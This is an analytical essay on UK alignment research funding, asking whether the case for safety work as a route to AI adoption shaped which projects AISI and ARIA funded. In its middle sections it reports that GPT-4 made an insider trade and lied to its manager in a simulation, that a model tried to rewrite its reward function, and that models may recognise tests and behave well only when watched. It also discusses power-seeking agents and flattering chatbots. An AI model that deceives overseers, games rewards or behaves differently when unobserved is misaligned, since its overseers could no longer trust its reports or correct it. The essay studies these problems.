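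### From the bottom of the page to the top

The adoption argument was part of the case for the Alignment Project from the start. The UK government's press release of 30 July 2025, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, opens with safety, security and human control. It warns that current ways of controlling AI will probably not be enough for more capable systems, and mentions only near the end that alignment removes a barrier to adoption. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the research would protect the public from the most serious risks and make AI better at delivering growth and jobs.

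The following February, the argument appeared nearer the top of the UK government's release about the grants, which mentioned public trust in its first paragraph. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said alignment research "tackles this head-on." The word "adoption" appears three times in each release, but all three uses in February came from the British government, while two of the three in July came from partners (a Canadian minister and a specialist at another British agency). The February release still included the warning about AI that people cannot control, but further down.

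The official grant notice for applicants, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, doesn't mention adoption. It sets out AISI's two questions: how to stop AI systems that try to endanger collective security, and how to design systems that don't try. Researchers usually call the first problem control. Neither question covers a mistake like a chatbot giving the wrong train time. AISI kept the same two questions on its website after the February awards, when it was expecting to invite more applications.

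The adoption argument became more prominent in public, but the research agenda did not change. This offers limited reassurance, because Narayan spoke after the reviewers had chosen the projects and could not have influenced their choices. The July release made a weaker version of the argument on the day the call opened, and there was no earlier round without it for comparison.

### How AISI chose the projects

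The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. The fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million by then, which works out at an average of £450,000 per project.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the first stage:

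- The proposal is relevant to the project's objectives.
- The team could feasibly do the work in the time and with the money it asks for.
- The idea is innovative and goes beyond small improvements to existing work.
- The work is "actionable," with tangible outputs and a plan for getting them to people who can use them.
- The team has the right skills and a reasonable budget.

None of these criteria covers whether a project would lead more people to use AI. The fourth comes closest, under which applicants are also told to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators "in order to safely develop and/or deploy AI systems." A proposal about everyday errors could do well on that criterion, since companies would like fewer of them. It would have more trouble showing relevance, but might still manage it, because the official notice describes alignment partly as making AI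 perform reliably when the stakes are high. A team working on errors in a hospital system might therefore have been funded, though a team working on the tone of customer service chatbots probably would not have been.

The rules left other ways for commercial aims to influence funding. Each funder in the coalition could score applications by its own criteria, so a company could in principle have favoured work that helped its products. The project also offered introductions to private investors, who need customers for what they fund, for "commercial alignment solutions." An adoption goal would probably show first in this commercial strand. But the February release did not mention venture capital when describing the project's support, although the website still listed it in August. That omission would be odd if ministers were pushing the fund towards the market.

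AISI also controlled the work fairly closely. Shortlisted applicants were to spend about four weeks improving their plans and budgets with one of its researchers before a separate panel decided. Winners are paid monthly, in arrears, when they report on agreed milestones. Mancuso and Broström suspected that loose contracts let Swedish grant winners drift from their funder's topic, and AISI's winners have less room to do that. Tight contracts would be bad for catastrophic-risk work if the milestones were based on user numbers or sales, but AISI agrees milestones for each project separately, and the guidance doesn't tie them to either.

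The call may also have nudged some of the roughly 740 unsuccessful teams towards research on loss of control, as calls in Sweden seem to have done with rejected applicants.

### What the money bought

AISI described three of the 60 projects to illustrate the range. The first, Scientist AI, belongs to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero wants to build an AI system that is safe by design. One part of the system tracks where information from the web came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate facts from opinions and is less likely to pick up bad behaviour from human conversation. Another part splits the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning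 that it should not pursue goals of its own. This is supposed to reduce the risk of deception.

The project would be easy to defend either as a way to increase adoption or as safety research. A model that can identify reliable sources will give better answers, and users will notice. But AISI presents the work as groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems, and ordinary customers have little reason to ask for a checker without goals.

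In the second project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. They will model how a system's behaviour adapts to its user's preferences over time, and what trade-offs follow. They will also study what a system should remember. Unlike a person, an AI system can be built to forget something on purpose, which may give developers another way to shape its behaviour. The theory is general, so it might apply to a shopping assistant or to a system trying to escape control, depending on who uses it.

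The third project is the hardest to classify. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and the grant pays to test it at a larger scale. The researchers hope to steer training towards aligned solutions. They will also examine whether a change to the model's architecture makes training faster and improves performance, which any AI company would want for reasons unrelated to safety. If only the architecture change succeeds, safety funding will have paid for a better way of building AI.

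Universities and partner organisations have described other awards. Stanford MS&amp;E's *MS&amp;E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports that Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system "that poses catastrophic risk." This is clearly catastrophic-risk work, but it mainly studies how the danger arises. The call asked for ways to reduce the danger, so AISI seems not to have interpreted it too narrowly. A second Stanford project, led by John Duchi, studies what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. Such data could also improve everyday products.

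Canada joined the coalition and funded four projects, each with 165,000 Canadian dollars for a year and possibly a second. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the projects. In one, Zhijing Jin is looking for provable guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together. In another, Yonatan Kahn will generate artificial data from simulated particle physics, where the right answers are known, to find out what models learn. Linglong Kong will test whether corrective training after a system is in use can be trusted as a safety mechanism or whether developers need something more fundamental, a finding that might be unwelcome to a funder interested only in adoption.

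Bei Jiang's project, on failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch, shows why such work is hard to sort into reliability research and catastrophic-risk research, since both use the same statistical methods. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10 million requests. A test of 100,000 requests will miss the problem about 99 times out of 100, but if people send the model 100 million requests a day, it will happen about ten times daily. If the failure is mild, this is a reliability problem that companies will hear about from customers, but if it helps someone build a weapon, it is a catastrophic risk.

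We can't estimate from these nine descriptions what share of the £27 million went to catastrophic risk. AISI picked three of them to show variety, and the others come from institutions publicising their own staff. An estimate would require sorting all 60 projects by their summaries, with separate categories for reliability work, catastrophic-risk work and theory that could serve either. The third category would need particular care, because most of the nine are theoretical. None is plainly about the everyday errors that Narayan's barrier of distrust brings to mind. If other work did take up a good part of the fund, I would guess from these examples that it was general machine-learning theory. AISI had invited people who had never thought about alignment, and some of them presumably proposed research they were already doing.

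### Why the agenda held

The people who ran the fund were worried about catastrophe. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, warned in the launch release that misaligned systems could act "beyond our ability to control, with profound global implications." He has since told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that developers should already have slowed down. With that view, he was not going to focus the call for proposals on customer complaints. His alignment team reviewed the applications, and the agenda consisted of questions for particular disciplines that only specialists could have written.

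The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a short statement from each of the project's seven advisers, and none mentions adoption. Buck Shlegeris hopes the research will clarify how severe the risks are as well as reduce them. He runs Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI that may be working against its developers. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln want provable guarantees. Bengio is also an adviser, and his organisation received a grant, but AISI says expert reviewers and a moderation board made the funding decisions, not the advisers.

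OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence the selection and only increases the number of already vetted projects that AISI can fund. The timing supports this, because the scientists had a list of promising applications before most of the new money arrived. Irving had written on Bluesky, a social network, that about 100 of the applications were very promising and that he was £13 million to £17 million short. The coalition then found another £12 million, which paid for more of the projects on the list.

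OpenAI also said it wanted conceptual, theoretical and "blue-sky" research that might still matter if today's methods stop working. It argued that companies are better placed to run experiments that need the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. This is a sensible division of labour, but a sceptic could add that AI companies are comfortable funding abstract theory because it rarely reflects badly on a particular product. Critics of the adoption justification worry about a different distortion. In this one, researchers would still study catastrophic risk, but with less attention to the systems now on sale.

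The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, before the project began, according to a note on Irving's essay *Why I joined AISI*. Some people took "security" to mean that the institute would narrow its work to hackers and weapons. But five months later it launched its largest programme on misaligned AI, and described the danger as a risk to "collective security." That phrase let work on loss of control fit the new name, whether or not anyone chose it for that reason. The change of name does not seem to have harmed work on misaligned AI.

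### The missing second round

The agenda remained in place after the speeches, but the programme has not had a second round. In February both the government and the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications would reopen that summer. By August, AISI had written on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026," though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI has not publicly given a reason.

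One possible reason is that the people who ran the project left, which would have made another round harder to run. In June, Irving and other members of the alignment team announced that they were starting a non-profit research organisation, first called Sequent and now Resolution, with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Their departure isn't evidence of a quarrel over the agenda. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he left because his partner would be better off in the United States, and he spoke warmly of working in government.

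Money is another possible explanation. The first round used up the £27 million, so a second needed new contributions from a government and a dozen or more partners. The British government was still willing to spend on AI and security in general. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* reports a plan of 24 October that gives the £415 million to four programmes, including £70 million for a software vulnerability centre. Cyberattacks already have visible victims, and a minister can point to attacks that the centre prevents.

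Nothing public suggests that ministers dropped the second round because alignment research did too little for adoption, but outsiders could not tell such a decision from one caused by a lack of staff. Narayan's argument clearly did not commit the government to anything. If distrust was one of the biggest barriers to adoption in February, it presumably still was in August.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not abandoned alignment. In October it was advertising, under that heading, for someone to lead work on the risks of AI agents and how to reduce them. The outside research it funds may change, though, because its other grants have dealt with more immediate dangers. AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, that offers up to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. An earlier scheme gave 20 projects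 up to £200,000 each to study what AI could do to systems like banking, transport and healthcare. AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* says society needs to become more resilient to AI's risks "so its benefits can be fully realised," which is close to the adoption argument.

Both schemes are older than the Alignment Project, so they did not replace it. But if AISI's future grants resemble them, its outside funding will shift towards near-term problems without anyone rewriting the alignment agenda. Studying one call at a time would miss this shift, so one would have to add up all of an agency's grants year by year.

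Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has meanwhile put far more into the scientists' new venture, Resolution, than the coalition put into the Alignment Project. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base grant of $108 million, about three times the value of the whole Alignment Project, and another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and need for computing power. The research will be at least as concerned with catastrophe, but it won't do quite the same job. Irving described his team's work at AISI as a bet on building the field, and the 60 grants brought in economists, physicists and statisticians. Resolution is betting more on automated research. It will pass on a small part of its money to others, but it doesn't currently plan to recruit researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and its founders acknowledge that this could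 hurt people early in their careers.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, which also aims to provide assurance. That is nearly four times what the Alignment Project had at its launch, as Transformer pointed out at the time. The programme supports teams working on subjects such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written specification.

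A proof of this kind can serve both purposes. Suppose an AI system controls part of an electricity grid, and engineers prove that it will never load a line beyond its limit. The proof gives the grid company a good reason to buy the system and protects the public from one way it could cause a blackout. But it covers only what the specification and the model of the grid include. If the specification doesn't forbid the system from deceiving its operators, a valid proof about power lines does not rule out deception. A programme trying to attract customers quickly would naturally start with specifications that engineers already know how to write.

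ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists Safeguarded AI under a theme called "Trust Everything, Everywhere," alongside the Scaling Trust programme. The heading sounds like the adoption justification, and at the launch of the Alignment Project ARIA's Nora Ammann predicted that alignment problems would "define the next decade of AI adoption." She also said she wanted mathematically rigorous assurances for advanced systems, which is an unusually demanding goal if the aim is only to reassure buyers. A theme's title is weak evidence of a change in the research. Establishing that Safeguarded AI had moved towards nearer-term uses would require comparing the specifications its teams first set out to prove with the ones they are working on now.

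## Does demand for reliable AI also pay for work on catastrophic risk?

A proof that an AI system will never overload a power line helps its maker sell the system and helps prevent a blackout. If most research on catastrophic risk were like this, justifying it as a way to increase adoption would do little harm, because people who pay for reliable AI would also be paying to avoid disasters. In the multitask model, work on reliability and work on catastrophic risk would then be complements.

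Many people have assumed that safety imposes an "alignment tax," the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to build an aligned system instead of a merely useful one. If the tax is high, a careful developer loses customers to a careless one. More optimistic writers point to "alignment windfalls," research that helps to align very capable future systems and also earns a company money within about a year. They reason that companies are always looking for profitable ideas, so anyone who finds and publicises a windfall can make AI safer without first persuading companies to care about safety.

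### Training from human feedback

The usual example of a windfall is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This doesn't make it helpful, because it might follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers therefore ask people which of several answers from the model they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second.

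*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reports that researchers first developed the method for safety. It also made AI systems much more helpful, because a model trained this way tries to work out what the user wants. The training also makes a chatbot less likely to insult people or explain how to commit a crime, so companies got a better product and fewer scandals from one technique.

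The method depends on people to judge the answers. They can tell whether a summary is clear, but as models improve, they will find it harder to judge work they don't fully understand, such as a long program with a hidden flaw. People also like to hear that they are right. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which human judges, and models that had learned from them, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. So the demand that made chatbots more helpful also gives companies a reason to let them flatter their users.

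### AE Studio's argument

AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, argues that the alignment tax can be negative, meaning that making a system safer can also make it more capable. Partly for that reason, it wants governments to invest in alignment, which it at first compared to clean energy. After decades of investment, solar and wind power became cheaper than fossil fuels in many places, so even people with no interest in the climate had a reason to buy them.

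*Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025) adapts this argument for American conservatives, using the F-16 fighter jet as its example instead of solar panels. Rosenblatt writes that the F-16's agility made it a success around the world, although military leaders had thought its advocates naive for wanting a light plane. He thinks alignment could succeed in the same way, and points out that the leading companies already use human feedback because they can't compete without it.

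The clean energy version has a footnote warning that the methods it praises are very unlikely to be enough to align superintelligent systems. The fighter jet version omits the warning, though it still calls alignment a hedge against existential threats. An official who read only the later version could easily conclude that whatever improves today's products will also be enough to align superintelligent systems.

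Rosenblatt lists ten papers in which methods related to alignment improved performance. In one, a fairly small model trained to criticise answers did so better than much larger models. In another, models trained to criticise wrong solutions became better at mathematics than models trained to imitate right ones, after only about 50,000 examples. These results are useful, but five of the ten papers are mainly about improving accuracy on mathematical, factual or planning problems. As he summarises them, none tests whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

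One of the papers, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, is about the earlier abilities a model can lose during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers got the best balance between old abilities and better alignment by averaging the model's weights from before and after the training. So RLHF, the standard example of a windfall, can also carry a small alignment tax.

The argument would also affect which research gets money. Rosenblatt suggests that computing centres on federal land should reserve a share of their capacity for "capability-friendly alignment R&D." This would exclude safety research that makes a model slower, more expensive or less likely to act, which companies have the least reason to fund themselves. He concedes that some alignment techniques won't improve performance. He also wants the government to make risky bets on neglected ideas, which could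 include some of the excluded work.

### What customers won't pay for

People who promote windfalls accept that some safety problems carry a tax, and give examples. Training an image-recognition model to withstand deliberate manipulation can make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. A company that expects the future to resemble the past doesn't need to check whether its model would become harmful only in unusual circumstances. Restricting what an AI agent may try while it learns costs more than letting it try anything.

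Their last example is power-seeking. An agent that gathers money, computing power or allies might be worth more to its owner in the short term than one that doesn't, so customers could end up paying for more dangerous systems. Delaney and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages a supply chain. It has to make complex plans and pursue its objectives persistently, and those tendencies worry people who study power-seeking. Some ways of limiting these tendencies would make the system less valuable.

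Advocates of safety windfalls propose three remedies for this, all of which could work. Regulation can make careless methods expensive, a company can win customers by advertising its safety record, as Volvo did with cars, and good engineers may prefer a responsible employer. But if customers are happy with power-seeking AI, a government that regulates it must have a reason other than sales, most obviously to prevent harm.

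### Work that has to be done in order

Another objection would apply even if every project helped with both kinds of safety. Research that makes AI more useful may also bring dangerous AI sooner, leaving less time for safety research that can't be sped up.

Some alignment researchers illustrate this with an invented example. Suppose that aligning a system with human-level abilities takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 go to separate five-year projects, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 go to four problems that take 25 years each, and more staff would not shorten them because every step depends on the one before. If human-level AI is 26 years away, four researchers who start now, one on each problem, will finish a year before it arrives.

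Now suppose a technique immediately completes all 900 person-years of the separate projects but makes human-level AI arrive two years earlier. The researchers would then fail, even though 90 percent of the work is done, because the four long problems still need 25 years and only 24 remain.

The slow part of the example stands for theory, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. In mathematics and physics, such work has sometimes had to wait for a new generation of researchers. The fast part stands mainly for observing how existing models behave, which many people can do at once. Demand for reliable products mostly funds this fast part, so it could speed up work that would have finished in time anyway while leaving less time for theory.

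The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If the longest problem took 10 years, losing two years out of 26 would do no harm and the trade would be excellent, but nobody knows how long that problem will take. AE Studio responds that companies will build more capable AI whatever alignment researchers do, so the world is better off if the methods that improve AI also make it safer. This argument is persuasive for a single project, which will hardly move the date by two years, but every company can make it about its own projects, and their combined effect does move the date.

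AI could also speed up the slow theoretical work. Rosenblatt wants AI agents to do alignment research on a large scale, and thinks this would be worthwhile even if only about 1 percent of their output were useful. Resolution, an organisation founded by former AISI scientists, is making a similar bet. If AI can do in months what used to take a generation of theorists, the objection is much weaker.

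### What companies and universities study

Companies' published papers give some idea of which problems they spend their own money on. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only research that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse, and put each paper in the category that fitted best. They also considered whether progress in each category would make a company's products more useful.

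| Category | Papers | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Yes, much more |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirectly, through better understanding of models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Yes, especially where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Indirectly, through lessons about building capable systems |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Some methods would make them less useful |
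| Honesty | 3 | Yes |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Unlikely in the near term |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Only by allowing wider use |
| Models built to show dangerous traits | 1 | Hardly |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Yes, as agents spread |
| Control of untrusted AI | 0 | Only by allowing wider use |

A rough sorting by the last column puts 44 of the 80 papers in categories that directly improve products and 28 in categories with an indirect benefit. The remaining 8 papers are in the other five categories, where a company would gain little or might lose.

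Commercial usefulness only partly explains how many papers a topic gets. Customers would value honest AI highly, yet there are only three papers on it. Interpretability has 19, most of them from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. They also point out that companies may withhold findings that would help competitors. If so, the published record looks less commercial than the research is.

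They expected three areas to progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or universities. The first was designing systems that are safe from the start. The second was the safety of interacting systems, where it is hard to tell which developer is to blame for a failure. The third was research on models that scientists deliberately build to show a dangerous trait, such as deception. A company that builds such models may alarm the public, encourage regulation and create evidence that it knew about a danger. They thought companies might take up control research if outsiders first showed that it was promising, so public money could be useful even for research that companies later pay for.

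Strauss and colleagues think companies instead favor research on speculative dangers over research on the harm that products already do. They studied 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. After adjusting for how many authors came from each institution, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12 percent of the universities'. But only 4 percent of the companies' papers, and 6 percent of the universities', dealt with high-risk uses such as medicine and finance or problems such as misinformation, persuasion and invented facts.

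Strauss and colleagues blame this gap on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that treats the model itself as the danger and emphasises unlikely catastrophes. If they are right, research has drifted away from everyday harm, which is the opposite of what critics of the adoption justification worry about.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Strauss and colleagues count both work on making chatbots more helpful and work on looking for signs of deception as alignment research. Delaney and colleagues count them separately, and found about ten papers on human feedback for every paper on power-seeking. Much of the apparent turn towards speculative danger may therefore have been work on better chatbots.

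Some of Strauss and colleagues' figures also fit the idea that companies study the problems their customers care about. Papers that mention invented facts, coding errors and similar inaccuracies made up about 1.6 percent of the companies' research output, twice the share at universities. Papers that mention misinformation made up nearly three times as large a share at universities as at the companies. Paying customers complain about wrong answers, but many victims of misinformation aren't customers of the company whose model produced it. The counts rely on keywords in titles and abstracts, and they miss research that companies don't publish.

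Peer-reviewed research leans more clearly towards reliability. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two large databases, followed the references of 11 influential papers, and sorted the 383 papers they kept by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data or corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems resisting correction or tampering with their own rewards, and included the few papers directly about existential risk.

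Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh welcome this breadth and worry that a focus on extinction drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons. Their method probably exaggerates the lean toward reliability work, since "robust" was one of their search terms and they left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where researchers often discuss or first publish work on advanced AI. The search ended in November 2023, well before British ministers called alignment a route to adoption, so academics already preferred reliability work without encouragement from that argument.

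*Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026, is a much larger count, covering 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. It treats safety and ethics as separate subjects, whereas Strauss and colleagues had put ethics and bias under safety. It also shows how fast the field has grown. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, went from 1,898 papers in 2020 to 5,286 in 2025. A topic that kept the same share of the conference would have had nearly three times as many papers in 2025, so a small or shrinking share doesn't mean that researchers have abandoned a subject.

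### When better models score as safer

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure whether a safety problem would shrink anyway as companies build more capable products, which counting papers can't show. They took the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

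They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the more capable of any two models always scored as safer, and −100 percent that it always scored as less safe.

| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long passages, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
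| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving good answers in conversation, used as a test of alignment | 78.7% |
| Not discriminating in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests mostly tracked capability, so companies can raise their scores on those tests by building better products. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers seeking grants may present ordinary capability work as safety research, and they advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow. A funder who takes that advice would stop paying for much of the work that customers most want.

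Some problems got worse as models improved. The more capable chatbots were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. They also knew more that could help someone make weapons, although that result is almost true by definition, because the test measures danger by how much a model knows. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 may be less safe than the much older and weaker GPT-2, because GPT-5 could produce a weapon design that GPT-2 could not.

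These correlations describe models from 2024 or earlier, and newer research on AI agents has found less consistent results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compares 18 models on three agent-safety tests. The first tests whether a model can recognise harmless behaviour in a record of what an agent did, the second whether it resists hostile instructions planted where it will encounter them, and the third whether it avoids carrying out harmful tasks. A model near the top on one test could be near the bottom on another, and the typical correlation between tests was only 0.22.

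The audit also shows that a small sample can mislead. Across seven models, recognising harmless behaviour seemed to conflict with avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but across all 18 the correlation was 0.02. A widely used measure can also mislead, because it gives no credit for recognising harmless behaviour. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 on it, better than five of the 21 models in that comparison. An agency that chose AI agents by one safety score might learn little about how they would do on another.

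### Which problems demand covers

Customers will pay to fix failures that they notice, suffer from and can trace to a product. Wrong answers, misunderstood instructions and breakdowns on unusual inputs are failures of this kind, and companies would work on them even without a government programme.

Cheating by AI agents fits it only partly. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played a stock trader in a simulation and was told to make money and obey the law. It made a profitable trade on inside information, then gave its manager a false explanation. In another experiment, a model tried to rewrite the function that set its reward.

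A bank whose agent traded like that could end up in court, and a company whose agent cheated on a programming task could get software that passes its tests but doesn't work. Both have a strong reason to pay for a remedy. People who worry about losing control of AI want one too, because a system that lies to its manager about a trade might also lie to the people meant to supervise it.

But customers and safety researchers may disagree about when the problem of cheating by AI agents is solved. A customer is satisfied once it stops finding cheating. By then the agents may have become honest, or they may have learned to cheat in ways that nobody catches.

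Demand for reliable AI also pays for only part of the interpretability work relevant to catastrophic risk. Interpretability can help a company find the source of everyday errors, but the company can stop looking once the errors stop, even if it doesn't know what else the model has learned. After the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, any developer has a reason to contain its agents, but a military will probably pay more than an office for protection against a model that is working against its owner.

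Demand for reliable AI helps less with models that recognise when they are being tested. A future system might behave well to pass a safety test and then act dangerously in use. Delaney and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cars, which produced lower emissions in environmental tests than on the road.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the scenarios it identifies as likely tests and in 20 percent of the others. If it identifies 96 percent of test scenarios as likely tests, testers will see misbehaviour in about 1.8 percent of scenarios (0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 20). The rate in ordinary use will be 20 percent if the model never identifies a scenario there as a likely test.

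Customers would soon complain about a model that visibly misbehaved in a fifth of its tasks, but not about one whose misbehaviour was rare or stayed hidden until the model had access to something important. Some buyers do care about such hidden or rare misbehaviour in advance, and AI Forge has asked universities for tests that a model can't recognise as tests, but most customers see only the good score.

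Demand also fails to fund safety work when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. A customer who wants help making a dangerous virus would be better served by a model without safeguards, and the people the virus would kill have no part in the sale. Companies do try to block such requests and remove such knowledge from their models, but they do so because of the law, their reputation or their own principles. Customers may even reward behaviour that researchers want to prevent, such as flattery or power-seeking.

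Finally, few customers will wait for theory that might take decades, or for a new kind of AI that is easier to prove safe but at first less capable than existing products. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting such designs, but noted that one version, which aims for mathematical guarantees, would still get plenty of attention because of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

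## Does safety research raise adoption?

Customers pay for some safety work because it improves what they buy. But ministers who defend safety research as a route to adoption are claiming that it leads people to use technology they would otherwise avoid. If it doesn't, a programme that relies on this defence will lose its justification when somebody checks.

### Twenty-five years of research on modified crops

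Between 1985 and 2000 the European Commission put about €70 million into 81 projects on the safety of genetically modified (GM) crops. FoodNavigator's *Biotech foods safe, EU report declares* (2001) reported that the researchers found no new risks to health or the environment "beyond the usual uncertainties of conventional plant breeding." Philippe Busquin, the research commissioner, presented the results in October 2001. He called such work "essential to reinforce public confidence," according to *EU round table dialogue aims to bridge GMO debate 'extremes'* from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. He also complained that the findings rarely reached the public debate.

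The European Commission went on to fund another 50 projects, worth about €200 million, which its report *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010) covers. The report's main conclusion, drawn from more than 130 projects over 25 years, is that GM organisms are "not per se more risky" than conventional plant breeding. The €200 million somewhat overstates spending on safety research, because nine of the 50 projects were about new techniques and products, such as industrial oils, rubber and vaccines, and at least four were about communicating with the public.

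Public support did not follow. In 2010 the Commission surveyed 30,800 people in 32 countries and found no country where a majority wanted to encourage GM food. Support ranged from 44 percent in Britain to 7 percent in Turkey. Among people with an opinion, support had fallen since 1996 from 66 to 35 percent in Spain and from 43 to 16 percent in France.

The EU's GM plantings are also tiny by world standards. EU farmers are allowed to grow only one GM crop, a maize that makes its own insecticide. They planted 70,317 hectares of it in 2024, all but 906 of them in Spain, and nineteen member states have opted out of growing it, according to Anses' *Demande de commentaires sur le rapport annuel (2024) de surveillance environnementale* (2026), a note from France's food and environmental safety agency. Farmers worldwide planted 216 million hectares of GM crops in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's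 *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*.

Adoption in Spain does not seem to have followed opinion. Support there fell by almost half, yet Spanish farmers have grown the maize since 1998, and the country is a major buyer of GM animal feed, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025*, a US Department of Agriculture report (Guerrero, 2025).

This doesn't prove that the research reassured no one, because support might have fallen further without it. Many people also never heard the results. The GMO-Compass team, which ran an EU-funded information website, wrote that the public hardly knew about the safety research and that signs of danger drew a much larger reaction than scientific explanations. Besides safety, people objected that GM food offered them little benefit, and they were more favorable to an apple that needed less pesticide than to GM food in general.

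Another of the Commission's projects compared what shoppers said with what they had bought. Of the people who had bought food labelled as GM, 48 percent thought they did not buy it. The researchers found such food on sale in only six of the ten countries they studied, and found fewer products than before labelling became compulsory. They concluded that a lack of supply was restricting people's choices. The study's partners included both the biotechnology industry's association and the European federation of consumer groups. If the conclusion is right, safety research had to convince supermarkets and governments as well as shoppers.

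### What balanced information did

Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues directly tested how information affects people's opinions of nanotechnology. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes the experiment. In December 2006 the team surveyed about 1,850 American adults, most of whom knew little or nothing about nanotechnology. Some 1,500 gave their opinions straight away. The other 350 first read two paragraphs, one about possible benefits and one about possible risks.

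Reading made no significant difference overall. In the first group, 53 percent thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 36 percent thought the opposite. In the second group, the figures were 57 and 38 percent. But people with different values moved in different directions, as their average scores on a four-point scale show (higher is more favourable).

| Respondents | Without the paragraphs | With the paragraphs |
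|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists, who dislike interference with markets and private initiative | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians, who hold the opposite values | 2.70 | 2.54 |

Earlier polls had given promoters some hope, because people who said they knew about nanotechnology liked it much more than people who didn't. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008) reports no support for the idea that familiarity increases approval. A likelier explanation is that people already inclined to like a technology read more about it.

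The experiment doesn't quite test safety research, though, because people read in the paragraph on risks that there had "not been conclusive research," and so were reacting to open questions. A closer test would be to tell one group that scientists had looked for a particular danger and either ruled it out or fixed it, then measure what people bought.

In a second experiment, people tended to side with a fictional expert whose values seemed close to their own, whichever side the expert took. When they saw experts with values like theirs on both sides, people with different outlooks disagreed less. A reassuring study from an agency known for promoting a technology may therefore mostly persuade people who already liked the technology.

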